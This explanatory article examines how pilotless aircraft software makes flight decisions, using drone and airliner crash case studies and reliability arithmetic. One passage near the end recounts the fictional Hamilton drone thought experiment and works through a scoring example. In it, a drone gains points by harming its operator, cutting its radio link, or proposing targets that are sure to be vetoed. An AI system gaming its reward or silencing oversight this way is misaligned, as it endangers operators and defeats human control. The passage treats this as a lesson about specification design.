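# Delegating critical decisions to software: the case of pilotless aircraft

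## How a pilotless aircraft makes decisions

A pilotless aircraft flies with no pilot on board, whether or not someone on the ground supervises it. Pilotless aircraft range from delivery drones of about 80 pounds to converted cargo planes and military aircraft with the wingspan of an airliner. In most of them, software chooses the turns, climbs and engine settings, rather than a person on the ground moving a stick. A remote supervisor, whom regulators and companies usually call the remote pilot, monitors one or more aircraft from the ground and can send them commands.

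Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on which international civil aviation rests, is headed "Pilotless aircraft". It says that an aircraft that can fly without a pilot may do so over a state's territory only with that state's special authorization and on the terms of that authorization. States also undertake to keep such flights "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for the treaty, has since interpreted "pilotless aircraft" to include both aircraft that a person steers from elsewhere and aircraft that follow a program by themselves. Article 8 establishes who gives permission for a flight, but not how much of the flying a state may let software do.

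Automation is software or machinery carrying out a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses its actions without a person's approval. An airliner's autopilot that flies an approach all the way to the runway is highly automated, but it has very little autonomy because the crew selected the approach. Most choices in a flight are small and easy to correct. A key decision is a choice in flight that can lead to deaths or the loss of the aircraft and is hard to undo, such as where to come down after an engine failure.

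### One flight from taxi to landing

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company that fits automatic flight systems to existing aircraft, plans to fly freight from Albuquerque, New Mexico, to Durango, Colorado, in a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. Albuquerque International Sunport announced the plan in *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026). Companies guard the details of their flight software, but the general pattern is standard engineering. On such a flight, the computer reads its sensors, estimates the aircraft's state, chooses an action and moves the controls. It repeats this cycle many times a second, in every phase of the flight.

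A person makes some of the choices before the engine starts. A NASA photograph shows Danah Tommalieh, a pilot and engineer at Reliable, entering a flight plan at a control centre in Mountain View before remotely operating a Caravan at the airport in Hollister, California. For the Durango run, the plan would specify the route, altitudes, reserve fuel and the airports to use if Durango closes.

**Sensing.** On the taxiway, the aircraft has to find the centreline and detect anything standing on it. Satellite receivers give its position, gyroscopes and accelerometers its motion, and pressure probes its airspeed and height. Joby Aviation, another Californian company, equips its Caravan with radar, cameras and lidar (a scanning laser rangefinder) to detect its surroundings, according to *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (Szondy, 2026). The designers chose the sensors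 and where they point, which also determines the blind spots. The flight plan adds the airport map and the runway. While the aircraft is moving, the computer can compare sensors and discount one that disagrees with the rest. The remote supervisor can stop the aircraft, and also relays a controller's spoken instruction to wait short of the runway, which no onboard sensor picks up.

**Estimating the state.** During the climb the computer has to combine readings that never quite agree. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the aircraft should be and then corrects the prediction towards the measurement:

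new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the satellite reading. Suppose the prediction is 3,000 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the reading is 3,020 metres with a standard deviation of 20 metres. K is then 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 3,004 metres. The computer does this calculation in flight, but designers supplied the reading's standard deviation, and the prediction's comes from their model of how quickly predictions lose accuracy.

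Designers usually also add a cut-off. In the example, the expected disagreement between prediction and reading is about 22 metres, so a cut-off at five times that figure rejects any reading more than 112 metres from the prediction. Someone had to judge, long before the flight, whether such a gap was more likely to mean that the receiver had failed, in which case rejecting the reading is right, or that the prediction had drifted, in which case it is wrong. The flight plan supplies little at this step beyond data such as the air pressure at the destination. The supervisor can send a newer pressure value, or switch off a suspect sensor if the designers provided a command for it.

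**Choosing an action.** Over the mountains, several sets of instructions apply at once. The simplest is to fly to the next point on the route. Another is for avoiding other aircraft. For this, Reliable combines its own radar with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system sponsored by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The developers of ACAS X modelled how aircraft move when they meet and assigned a penalty to each outcome. They then had a computer work out which advice had the lowest average penalty for each combination of distance, height and closing speed. The results are stored in a table, where the aircraft looks up the advice in flight.

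The aircraft's decision depends heavily on the penalties that people assign to each outcome. In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000,000 and an avoidance manoeuvre a penalty of 50. Staying level has a 1 in 10,000 risk of collision, so its expected penalty is 100. Climbing cuts the risk to 1 in 100,000, so its expected penalty is 10 plus 50 for the manoeuvre, or 60, and the aircraft climbs. If a person raises the manoeuvre penalty to 100, the expected penalty for climbing becomes 110, and the aircraft stays level in the same traffic.

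Weather is harder because the rules can conflict. The FAA advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from a severe thunderstorm, which is easy to program as a rule. But the detour may need more fuel than the plan allows, and the aircraft then cannot follow both this rule and its rule on reserve fuel. Unless someone has ranked the two rules beforehand, the aircraft has to request instructions from its supervisor, who can send a new route. Joby's Caravan, for example, accepts updated flight plans mid-mission, according to Edwards Air Force Base in *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*. Designers also decide whether the aircraft must wait for a person's approval (human in the loop), acts while a person watches and can stop it (on the loop), or acts where nobody can affect the decision in time (out of the loop).

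Lost link is the loss of the radio or satellite connection between the aircraft and its supervisor. Designers decide how many seconds without a signal count as a lost link, and the flight plan specifies whether the aircraft should then continue to Durango, circle and wait, or divert. The aircraft detects the loss and follows that procedure. The supervisor can telephone air traffic control but can't change anything on board until the link returns, so every remaining choice depends on what people decided beforehand. These procedures are still being tested. Reliable Robotics lists a December 2025 NASA contract to flight-test contingency procedures.

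As the aircraft approaches Durango, actuators move its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. A simple control law for banking sets the aileron in proportion to the difference between the target and current bank angles, minus a term proportional to the current roll rate. Designers choose the two multipliers and check them in flight tests. The flight plan gives the runway and the expected landing weight, which determines the approach speed. The aircraft calculates the rest in flight, including how far to point the nose into the crosswind and when to raise it for touchdown. A supervisor cannot easily help with these adjustments because a signal through a high-orbit satellite takes about half a second to go out and come back. It makes more sense for the supervisor to send a broad command, such as "abandon the landing and climb".

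Landing is also where an aircraft most easily reaches its operating limits, the bounds of the conditions its system was designed and tested for. The computer can enforce a crosswind limit simply by estimating the wind and comparing it with a number, but a limit that nobody turned into a measurement is much harder to enforce. For example, if every test runway had clear markings, clear markings are an operating limit even if nobody recorded them as one.

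### Written rules and learned components

Much of the software on this flight consists of hand-written rules, such as "after 30 seconds without a valid signal, begin the lost-link procedure". An engineer can read that line, trace it to a requirement and test it at 29 and 31 seconds. A component learned from data contains no such line. To make one that finds runways in camera images, developers collect pictures, label the runways, and use a training program to adjust a large set of numerical weights until the output matches the labels. Nobody can point to the weight that stands for "runway", so testers have to show the component new pictures and count the errors. The count holds for similar pictures, but may not hold for pictures taken in snow or low sun.

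Joby's system descends from one by Xwing, whose autonomy division Joby bought in 2024, and Xwing's work included computer vision, as Case notes in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*. Most computer vision today uses learned components. These seldom keep learning in the air, because developers normally freeze the weights before the flight, just as they freeze the rules.

Delegating a decision to software means that people make it in advance, for cases they had to imagine. This has advantages, because a design team has months to debate a rule and can run it through a million simulated flights, while a pilot with a failing engine has seconds. Airline crews also follow checklists written years before, but they can notice when a checklist does not fit. Software can detect a misfit only if someone foresaw that kind of misfit and wrote a test for it.

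ACAS X and learned components can handle many situations that no one imagined individually, which is the best reason for using them. Their developers still had to anticipate the range of situations, including which quantities describe an encounter, how other aircraft are likely to move, and what sorts of runway to photograph. An error in these assumptions is harder to find than a bad line in a list of rules, because there is no written rule to inspect.

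### Where things stood in late 2026

Joby made the most publicised flight of the year in September 2026. Its converted Caravan, the J208, travelled a total of 3,199 miles from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina, with stops in Phoenix, Fort Worth and at Shaw Air Force Base, according to AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. Szondy dates the trip to 7–14 September. The system handled the taxiing, take-off, navigation and landing on every leg.

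A safety pilot was on board but, by Joby's account, made no control inputs. According to Szondy, the aircraft flew under an experimental certificate and FAA rules required the safety pilot. Some coverage gave a different impression. The BOL News article *Joby takes aviation technology across the U.S. with autonomous flight* opened with the words "A flight with no pilot" and mentioned the safety pilot a paragraph later.

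Control inputs are a narrow measure, though. *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (Joby Aviation, 2026) describes the company's method as "supervised autonomy", in which a pilot on the ground is in command, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. On this trip the pilot was up to 2,323 miles away. *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US* (TechSpot, 2026) credits the system with the diversions around thunderstorms, but the pilot could update the flight plan and may have chosen some of them. The trip is good evidence that software can taxi, take off and land at a series of airports, including some that Case says were new to it, but much weaker evidence about whether the software or the pilot made the key decisions.

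Reliable Robotics is working towards regular freight service under the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, a US government scheme of eight projects that gathers flight data for future FAA rules. In June, the U.S. Department of Transportation said in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) that it expected the company's test operations to begin in August 2026. They seem to have begun later. On 31 August, the FAA (2026) announced the programme's first remotely piloted test flight, made in Louisiana by a cargo aircraft from another company, Elroy Air. Ryan (2026) reported in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* that Reliable's Caravan flew its demonstration in mid-October, and on 22 October Daleo (2026) wrote in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* that operations under the programme had begun.

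It is less clear whether anyone was on board. Ryan notes that the FAA did not specify. Nexithon Technologies reports in *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026) that a safety pilot was in the cabin, but dates the flight to 21 October, the day after Ryan's report appeared. Either there was a second flight or Nexithon's account is unreliable.

In November 2023, Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody aboard for about twelve minutes near Hollister, under a supervisor some 50 miles away, according to AGI in *Gli ex ingegneri di SpaceX che sviluppano gli aerei senza pilota* (2026). Routine service still needs FAA approval. The company's chief executive expects approval in 18 to 24 months for a first product, which keeps a pilot in the cockpit, and in no less than three years for flights without one. The FAA has not confirmed these targets.

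Small drones are far ahead in numbers. In November 2026 Mint reported that Amazon counted nearly 6,000 flights a day by its Prime Air delivery service. *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* (Javed) gives the same figure for packages delivered. The pace must be recent, because Amazon reports hundreds of thousands of deliveries for the whole year, and 6,000 a day since January would total well over a million. The drone, the MK30, carries up to five pounds and flies about seven and a half miles from its base. Michael Healander, who heads a company that coordinates drone traffic, says a pilot monitors it.

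Joby's system has made just over 400 flights in total, while Amazon's drones make about 6,000 a day. At Amazon's rate, a situation that arises once in a million flights will occur roughly every five and a half months, and the drone will respond according to whatever instructions its designers gave it.

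## When software follows its instructions and the result is wrong

Software can bring an aircraft down in four ways. The code may depart from its specification (the written statement of what the software has to do), which is what most people mean by a bug. There may be a specification fault, where the software follows its specification but the specification is wrong for the situation. Sound code may receive a false input, such as a bad height reading. Or someone may fly the aircraft outside its operating limits.

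The difference matters because software tests usually compare the software's behaviour with its specification. These tests catch the first fault, but an aircraft can pass all of them and still crash because of any of the other three.

### One rule and four faults

A delivery drone needs a rule like "if landed, cut the motors", because propellers that keep spinning on the ground can injure people or tip the drone over. Cutting the motors in the air destroys the aircraft. No sensor measures "landed" directly, so an engineer has to define it using what sensors do measure. A specification might define it as the downward rangefinder showing less than 10 centimetres for one full second.

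If a programmer leaves out the one-second wait that the specification requires, a single stray reading will stop the motors. A tester who feeds the software a half-second stray reading will find the mistake, and fixing it takes one line of code.

Suppose the code has no bugs, but a parcel fails to drop and hangs in front of the rangefinder. The rangefinder correctly measures 8 centimetres to the nearest surface, which is the parcel. The software waits one second and cuts the motors while the drone is 60 metres above the ground. This is a specification fault, because whoever wrote the definition of landing assumed that the nearest surface below a drone is the ground.

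A false input is a wrong reading, for example when an electrical fault makes the rangefinder show zero at any height. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a bad reading from one angle sensor set off automatic nose-down commands. The fourth fault can occur in a drone that has no defect. If the design team tested landings only on firm ground and a customer takes the drone to sea, it may settle on a ship's deck for a second, stop its motors and slide off when the deck rolls.

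In real cases, the fault can be hard to assign to a single source. One engineer could blame a broken rangefinder and another a specification that relied on a single rangefinder, and both would have a point. A workable test is to ask whether preventing a repeat would require changing the code, the specification, the sensor, or the permission to fly in those conditions. Often, more than one would have to change.

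### Amazon's losses in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones followed almost exactly this rule at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house shortly before 10 a.m., flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes √(2 × 66 / 9.8), or about 3.7 seconds, so nobody on the ground could have done much to prevent the crash.

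Bloomberg reviewed documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. According to them, faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as if they had landed, and a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

Sources disagree on whether it rained. Bloomberg described light rain, and Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* says that Amazon reportedly linked the software problem to drizzle. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB record, WPR25LA063, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and does not mention rain. The record also lists the weather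 as good enough to fly by sight, which light rain does not rule out. A final report normally takes precedence over earlier documents, so if FLYING describes it correctly, the rain explanation is now doubtful, though both versions include the software update.

The previous model, the MK27, detected landings with lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors detected one. At 217 feet both prongs would have been extended, so the lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It has not explained why, although one source pointed out that the MK27 was meant to land in customers' gardens, while the MK30 drops its parcels from about 13 feet.

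Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Her general point is fair, since switches also fail, but with the two-of-three vote, this crash would have required a switch to fail as well as the lidar. Amazon's remedy follows similar reasoning. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that the company has added "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent a false reading from causing another crash.

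Amazon suspended deliveries in January 2025 to change the drone's software, but told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were not the primary reason. It had also found that dust around Phoenix could disturb the altitude readings. On 12 March, the FAA approved the changes, including some to altitude sensing.

The motor rule received a false input and worked as written. Letting that input stop the motors at 200 feet looks like a specification fault, at least if Bloomberg's sources are right that nothing on board could override the lidar. It is less clear what went wrong inside the update. The engineers may have specified the wrong sensitivity if rain interfered with the lidar, but a coding error becomes more likely if the day was dry. The NTSB's one-sentence probable cause is consistent with both explanations.

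### Watchkeeper: landings too early and too late

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft that lands itself. It weighs up to 500 kilograms and has a wingspan of nearly 11 metres. Its software has registered landings that had not happened and failed to detect one that had. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains how this happened.

Watchkeeper's forerunner, the Hermes 450, had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Thales, the manufacturer, told the inquiry that some of these switches had failed and that rough landing strips would damage more of them. It therefore removed the switch and had the software infer a touchdown from the aircraft's movements. Watchkeeper does have a switch on the nose wheel, which stops the radar and a powerful laser from operating on the ground, but the flight computer does not use it to detect a landing.

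The software checks for a touchdown only in landing mode, and normally only after the laser altimeters read less than 1 metre. When the main wheels hit the runway, the aircraft jolts upwards, and then the nose drops as the front wheel comes down. The software registers a touchdown if the difference between the vertical acceleration and the pitch rate exceeds a threshold.

An example with invented numbers shows the weakness in this test. With a threshold of 5, a touchdown with an acceleration of +3 and a pitch rate of −3 gives a difference of 6 and counts as a touch. A gust that drops the nose at −6 with no upward acceleration also gives 6. The inquiry noted that the acceleration does not have to be positive if the nose is falling fast enough. The software therefore relies heavily on the 1-metre condition to avoid counting gusts higher up.

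Crews can unintentionally weaken that condition by selecting Master Override, a command that makes the aircraft continue its landing even when the software would otherwise abandon it. If the laser altimeters then fail or disagree late in the approach, the software starts checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1, because satellite heights can be wrong by several metres. Once the software registers a landing, it uses the tail to push the nose down so that the front wheel can steer, which puts the aircraft into a dive if it is still in the air.

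Aircraft WK031 crashed in this way at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. According to FlightGlobal, the crew worried about how the laser altimeters would perform over a wet runway and selected Master Override. In turbulence, the computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 metres) up, too high for the normal 1-metre condition but well within the 20-metre one. The aircraft dived into the runway. The crew's display showed a landing, and they learned of the crash from a call on the tower frequency.

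WK006 later crashed at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015, in fog with 200 metres of visibility. The ground radar that normally guides the landing was out of service, and the aircraft had already abandoned two approaches by itself. The crew selected Master Override for the third. At 23 feet (7 metres), the tail moved and the aircraft pitched 35 degrees nose-down into the runway. The height and sequence closely resemble those of WK031.

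Both crashes look like specification faults. The designers wrote Master Override for approaches on which going around would be more dangerous than landing, but it relaxed the height condition in the kind of weather where the movement test depended on it most. Bad weather also affects the altimeters. The inquiry mentions ground-proximity warnings triggered only by cloud beneath the aircraft, which is a false input.

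The inquiry's list of overrides also contains a small example of the first fault. A footnote lists as a known problem that the commands for ground proximity and altitude deviation "are swapped". Either the code or the manual did not match what the designers intended.

Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* describes the loss of WK050 on 13 June 2018. The aircraft touched down beyond its planned point at West Wales Airport, and the computer failed to register the landing. As the aircraft neared the end of the runway, the software abandoned the landing, powered up the engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond the intended landing point.

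According to the investigators, the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have tried to land again. The pilot's command therefore brought down an aircraft that was recovering from an error. To someone in the ground station, however, an aircraft suddenly accelerating off the end of a runway may not appear to be recovering. Forces News does not explain why the computer did not detect the touchdown, so the fault could lie in the specification, the code or a sensor. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the investigation report under freedom of information law after removing details that it said would harm a contractor's commercial interests or relations with allies.

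Forces News counts five aircraft lost out of a fleet of 54. The other two crashed in early 2017. Janes reports that ice in one aircraft's airspeed probe disrupted its flight controls until it stalled. This was a false input, and perhaps also a flight outside the operating limits. Investigators believed the other had a computer failure that left it without a working back-up, which is ordinary equipment failure and does not belong under any of the four headings.

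### Lufthansa 2904

An airliner with two pilots on board had the same problem more than twenty years before WK050. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and had added speed as their flight manual instructed. According to the accident report, in the version hosted by the University of Bielefeld, the aircraft was about 20 knots above the recommended minimum speed as it passed 50 feet. Its airspeed and ground speed imply a tailwind of roughly 13 knots at that point, which grew to about 18.

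The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left wheels touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with the aircraft still moving at 154 knots over the ground. Until then, the software kept the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that rise to reduce lift) locked. These were two of the main means of stopping, and the software released them only when the shock absorbers on both sides had compressed. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the touchdown was so light that the left shock absorber did not compress far enough for the computer to treat it as a landing.

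Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* says that the wheel brakes had a separate condition and worked only once the wheels were turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. Tyres can skim over standing water without turning that fast. The pilot tried the brakes after the aircraft first touched the runway, got no response and asked his colleague to help. The aircraft ran off the runway. Saarland University's *The Software Horror Picture Show* records that one crew member and one passenger died.

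This was a specification fault. The code followed its definition of a landing, which did not cover an aircraft rolling fast on one set of wheels. The definition was also slightly circular, because the spoilers help to press the wheels onto the runway, and the software raised them only once the wheels were pressed down. Still, there was good reason for a strict definition, because spoilers that rise during an approach can drop an airliner short of the runway.

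### The price of being sure

A numerical example shows why designers cannot simply make landing detection stricter. Suppose an aircraft carries two detectors that fail independently, and each reports a false landing once in 10,000 flights and misses one real landing in 1,000.

If the software requires both detectors to report a landing, a false report needs two simultaneous errors, which has a probability of 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. But the software now misses a real landing if either detector does, so misses rise to 1 − 0.999², or about 2 in 1,000. If the software accepts a report from either detector, misses fall to 1 in a million, but false reports rise to about 2 in 10,000.

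A third detector reduces both kinds of error. Under a two-of-three vote like the MK27's, the system is wrong only when at least two detectors are wrong at once, and there are three possible pairs. The table applies each rule to an imaginary fleet that makes 6,000 flights a day, using invented error rates.

| Rule | False landings | Missed landings | At 6,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | A false landing every 1.7 days; 6 misses a day |
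| Both of two | 1 in 100 million | About 2 in 1,000 | A false landing every 46 years; 12 misses a day |
| Either of two | About 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1.2 false landings a day; a miss every 5½ months |
| Two of three | About 3 in 100 million | About 3 in 1 million | A false landing every 15 years; a miss every 8 weeks |

These figures hold only if the detectors fail independently, and two identical prongs in the same mud may well fail together. A third sensor also adds weight, cost and maintenance.

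With only two detectors, the choice depends on which error does more harm. Requiring both detectors to report a landing, instead of either one, removes about 2 false landings in 10,000 flights and adds about 2 missed landings in 1,000. The stricter rule is therefore better whenever a false landing does more than ten times as much harm as a missed one. This is easily true for a drone over a neighbourhood, because a false landing drops the drone from the sky, while a missed one leaves the propellers running on the pad until someone stops them. The stricter rule was also reasonable on average for the A320, since most missed landings would lose only a few seconds of braking, but losing those seconds was far more harmful on a wet runway with a tailwind.

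The harm each error can do changes during a flight, and a good specification can change with it. It can require more evidence of a landing when the aircraft is high and less when it is near the ground, as Watchkeeper's 1-metre condition did until an override relaxed it. It can also give each action its own test. For instance, software could raise the spoilers partway on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before allowing reverse thrust. Each refinement adds more conditions, and the people writing the specification have to get all of them right.

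### A fighter's weight and balance

These faults also occur in phases of flight other than landing. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, a pilotless fighter General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off near a company airfield in the California desert. The crash injured no one but destroyed the aircraft. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics traced the cause to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity" and said it had corrected the software. Flights resumed on 21 May.

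The type of autopilot explains why such an error can be fatal. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of the company's aeronautical division, discusses a new "non-linear inversion" design for hard manoeuvres. An autopilot of this general kind works backwards from the required motion, using a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce it. If the mass in the model is 10 per cent too low, the calculated force will be too. An error in the centre of gravity can be worse, because the further back the real centre of gravity lies, the less stable the aircraft is in pitch. If it lies further back than the model assumes, the calculated control movement can swing the nose much too far.

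These accounts do not show which of the four faults was responsible. A programmer may have mistyped a correct formula, the formula itself may have been wrong for that fuel load (a specification fault), or someone may have entered the wrong weight before the flight. The word "miscalculation" and a repair in software both fit the first two explanations better, although changing the software to reject implausible weights would also be a software repair.

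Alexander compared the new autopilot's roughly 43 flights with nearly 700,000 on the company's standard one. If an aircraft has a chance p of failing on each flight, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so even 43 perfect flights would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent. The Air Force's defence is that it deliberately takes such risks in testing to avoid taking them in operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. That seems fair when the aircraft is flying over a desert with nobody on board.

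The same article distinguishes the autopilot from the "AI pilot", the mission software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing. The AI pilot selects manoeuvres, and the autopilot carries them out. The public finding concerns only the autopilot, so the crash provides little evidence about AI pilots, though it does show how much they depend on the autopilot.

### When nobody writes the definition

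An engineer could train a component to recognise a landing from 10,000 recorded and labelled examples, instead of writing a definition of "landed". The component could well work better than Watchkeeper's subtraction, because it can combine many more signals. It might even recognise a light touchdown on one set of wheels, if the recordings include some.

A learned component can have the same four faults, but they are harder to tell apart. Its specification is usually a rate, such as no more than one false landing in 10,000 flights. If it causes a false landing on flight 4,000, it may still meet that specification, and there is no line of code to correct. Specification faults are now in the choice of recordings and labels. If all 10,000 landings took place on asphalt, for example, asphalt becomes an unstated operating limit. The other software treats the component as another sensor, so its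 mistakes become false inputs to written rules that work correctly.

A learned detector still involves a trade-off between reporting false landings and missing real ones. It typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and a person chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as a landing. A higher cut-off means fewer false landings and more misses.

Testing such a component by counting its errors takes many flights. Amazon made more than 5,000 test flights before it resumed deliveries in 2025, according to Daleo. Those flights tested the whole drone, including its written rules. By the 3/n formula, 5,000 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,700. For the imaginary fleet with 6,000 flights a day, a rate just below that would still mean three or four failures daily. Developers can add simulations and deliberately difficult tests. Amazon tests the MK30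 with obstructed landing zones and fog, according to FLYING.

In November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". Developers commonly use learned components to find clear landing spots and detect thin cables. To test a requirement such as "avoid obstacles", testers need to know how thin a cable has to be before the drone is allowed to miss it. Someone has to choose that thickness, and a smaller value means more false alarms from twigs and shadows.

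Developers train some learned components without labelled examples. They define a score, and the training program looks for behaviour that raises it. The best-known story of this going wrong is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points by destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone attacked its operator for vetoing some of the strikes and, after training was changed to penalise that, destroyed the communications tower instead. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

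The scenario of a drone that turns on its operator is sound as a thought experiment about specification. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each target it destroys, and its operator vetoes three of ten targets. A drone that obeys scores 70, and one that harms the operator to prevent the vetoes scores 100. A penalty of 1,000 points for harming the operator rules out that method, but the drone can still score 100 by cutting the radio link. If the designers instead award 15 points for each veto the drone obeys, obedience scores 115 and silencing the operator scores 100. But a refused strike is then worth more than a completed one, so the drone scores highest by proposing targets its operator is certain to refuse.

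## Why identical aircraft can fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards or aircraft. The two MK30s that cut their motors four minutes apart in Pendleton were running the same software update, so a second aircraft gave no protection against the fault in the first.

Copies of a program make the same mistakes because the same instructions produce the same result from the same inputs. Real inputs differ slightly, so a fault may affect only one aircraft if it depends on a stray reading, but will probably affect many if it depends on something the whole fleet shares, such as a route, a type of weather or a date.

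Pilots' mistakes vary more than those of identical software, because ten crews flying into the same airport have slept differently and look out of the window at different moments, and later crews may have heard earlier ones on the radio. Training and procedures still make crews act alike to some extent. The Lufthansa crew at Warsaw added speed as their manual required, and any other crew following it would have done the same. In both the 2014 and 2015 Watchkeeper crashes, the crew had selected Master Override in bad weather.

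One person's mistake can also become a common cause of failure if a system copies it to every aircraft. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, the whole flight area was 59 feet out of position, which moved the show closer to the spectators. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the pilot also failed to update the drones' virtual boundary and continued after losing control of 43 of them. One drone severely injured a seven-year-old boy. The company now requires a second pilot and an independent check of the settings.

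### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Reliability engineers use a simple formula for this, called the beta-factor model. Suppose an aircraft has two channels, such as two flight computers, and either can do the job alone. Each fails with probability p, and a share b of the failures has a common cause that disables both. The aircraft loses both channels if the common cause occurs or if two separate faults coincide:

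probability that both fail = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

If p is 1 in 10,000 and b is zero, the probability of a double failure is 1 in 100 million. If b is 10 per cent, the probability rises to about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the first term. A fairly modest share of common causes therefore makes a double failure about a thousand times more likely. In the table, which adds a third identical channel, the common cause is assumed to disable all three.

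| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1% | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

Once common causes dominate, a third copy adds almost no protection. Reducing b helps far more, but b is hard to estimate. Engineers can find p by running units until they fail, but common-cause failures are so rare that they often have to rely on judgement to estimate b.

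Under the same formula, once the first channel has failed, the chance that the second has failed too is roughly b. With b at 10 per cent, that is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000. The first failure is therefore a strong warning about every other copy, though it is useful only if someone can act on it in time.

A common cause of failure may make a fleet's losses much harder to handle, even if the average number of losses stays the same. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on a given day. If they fail independently, the operator loses about one a day. If every failure has a cause common to the whole fleet, the operator typically goes years without a crash and then loses all 1,000 drones in a day.

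### Two drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The times below come from NTSB records reproduced on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
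| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves Amazon's base |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves on a similar route |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned the surroundings from rooftops each morning and again around midday. An obstacle that went up just after the morning scan could stand for about five hours before the next one. Official records might not have shown the crane either. Its operator put its height at 197.3 feet, and US rules generally require notice to the FAA only for structures taller than 200 feet, with stricter limits near airports.

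The drones were supposed to fly at about 200 feet, but the operator estimated that the collisions happened at 150 to 165 feet. One of these figures may be wrong, or the drones may have descended before impact. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds of data. It may have fallen after hitting the boom, but FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the descent came before the impact.

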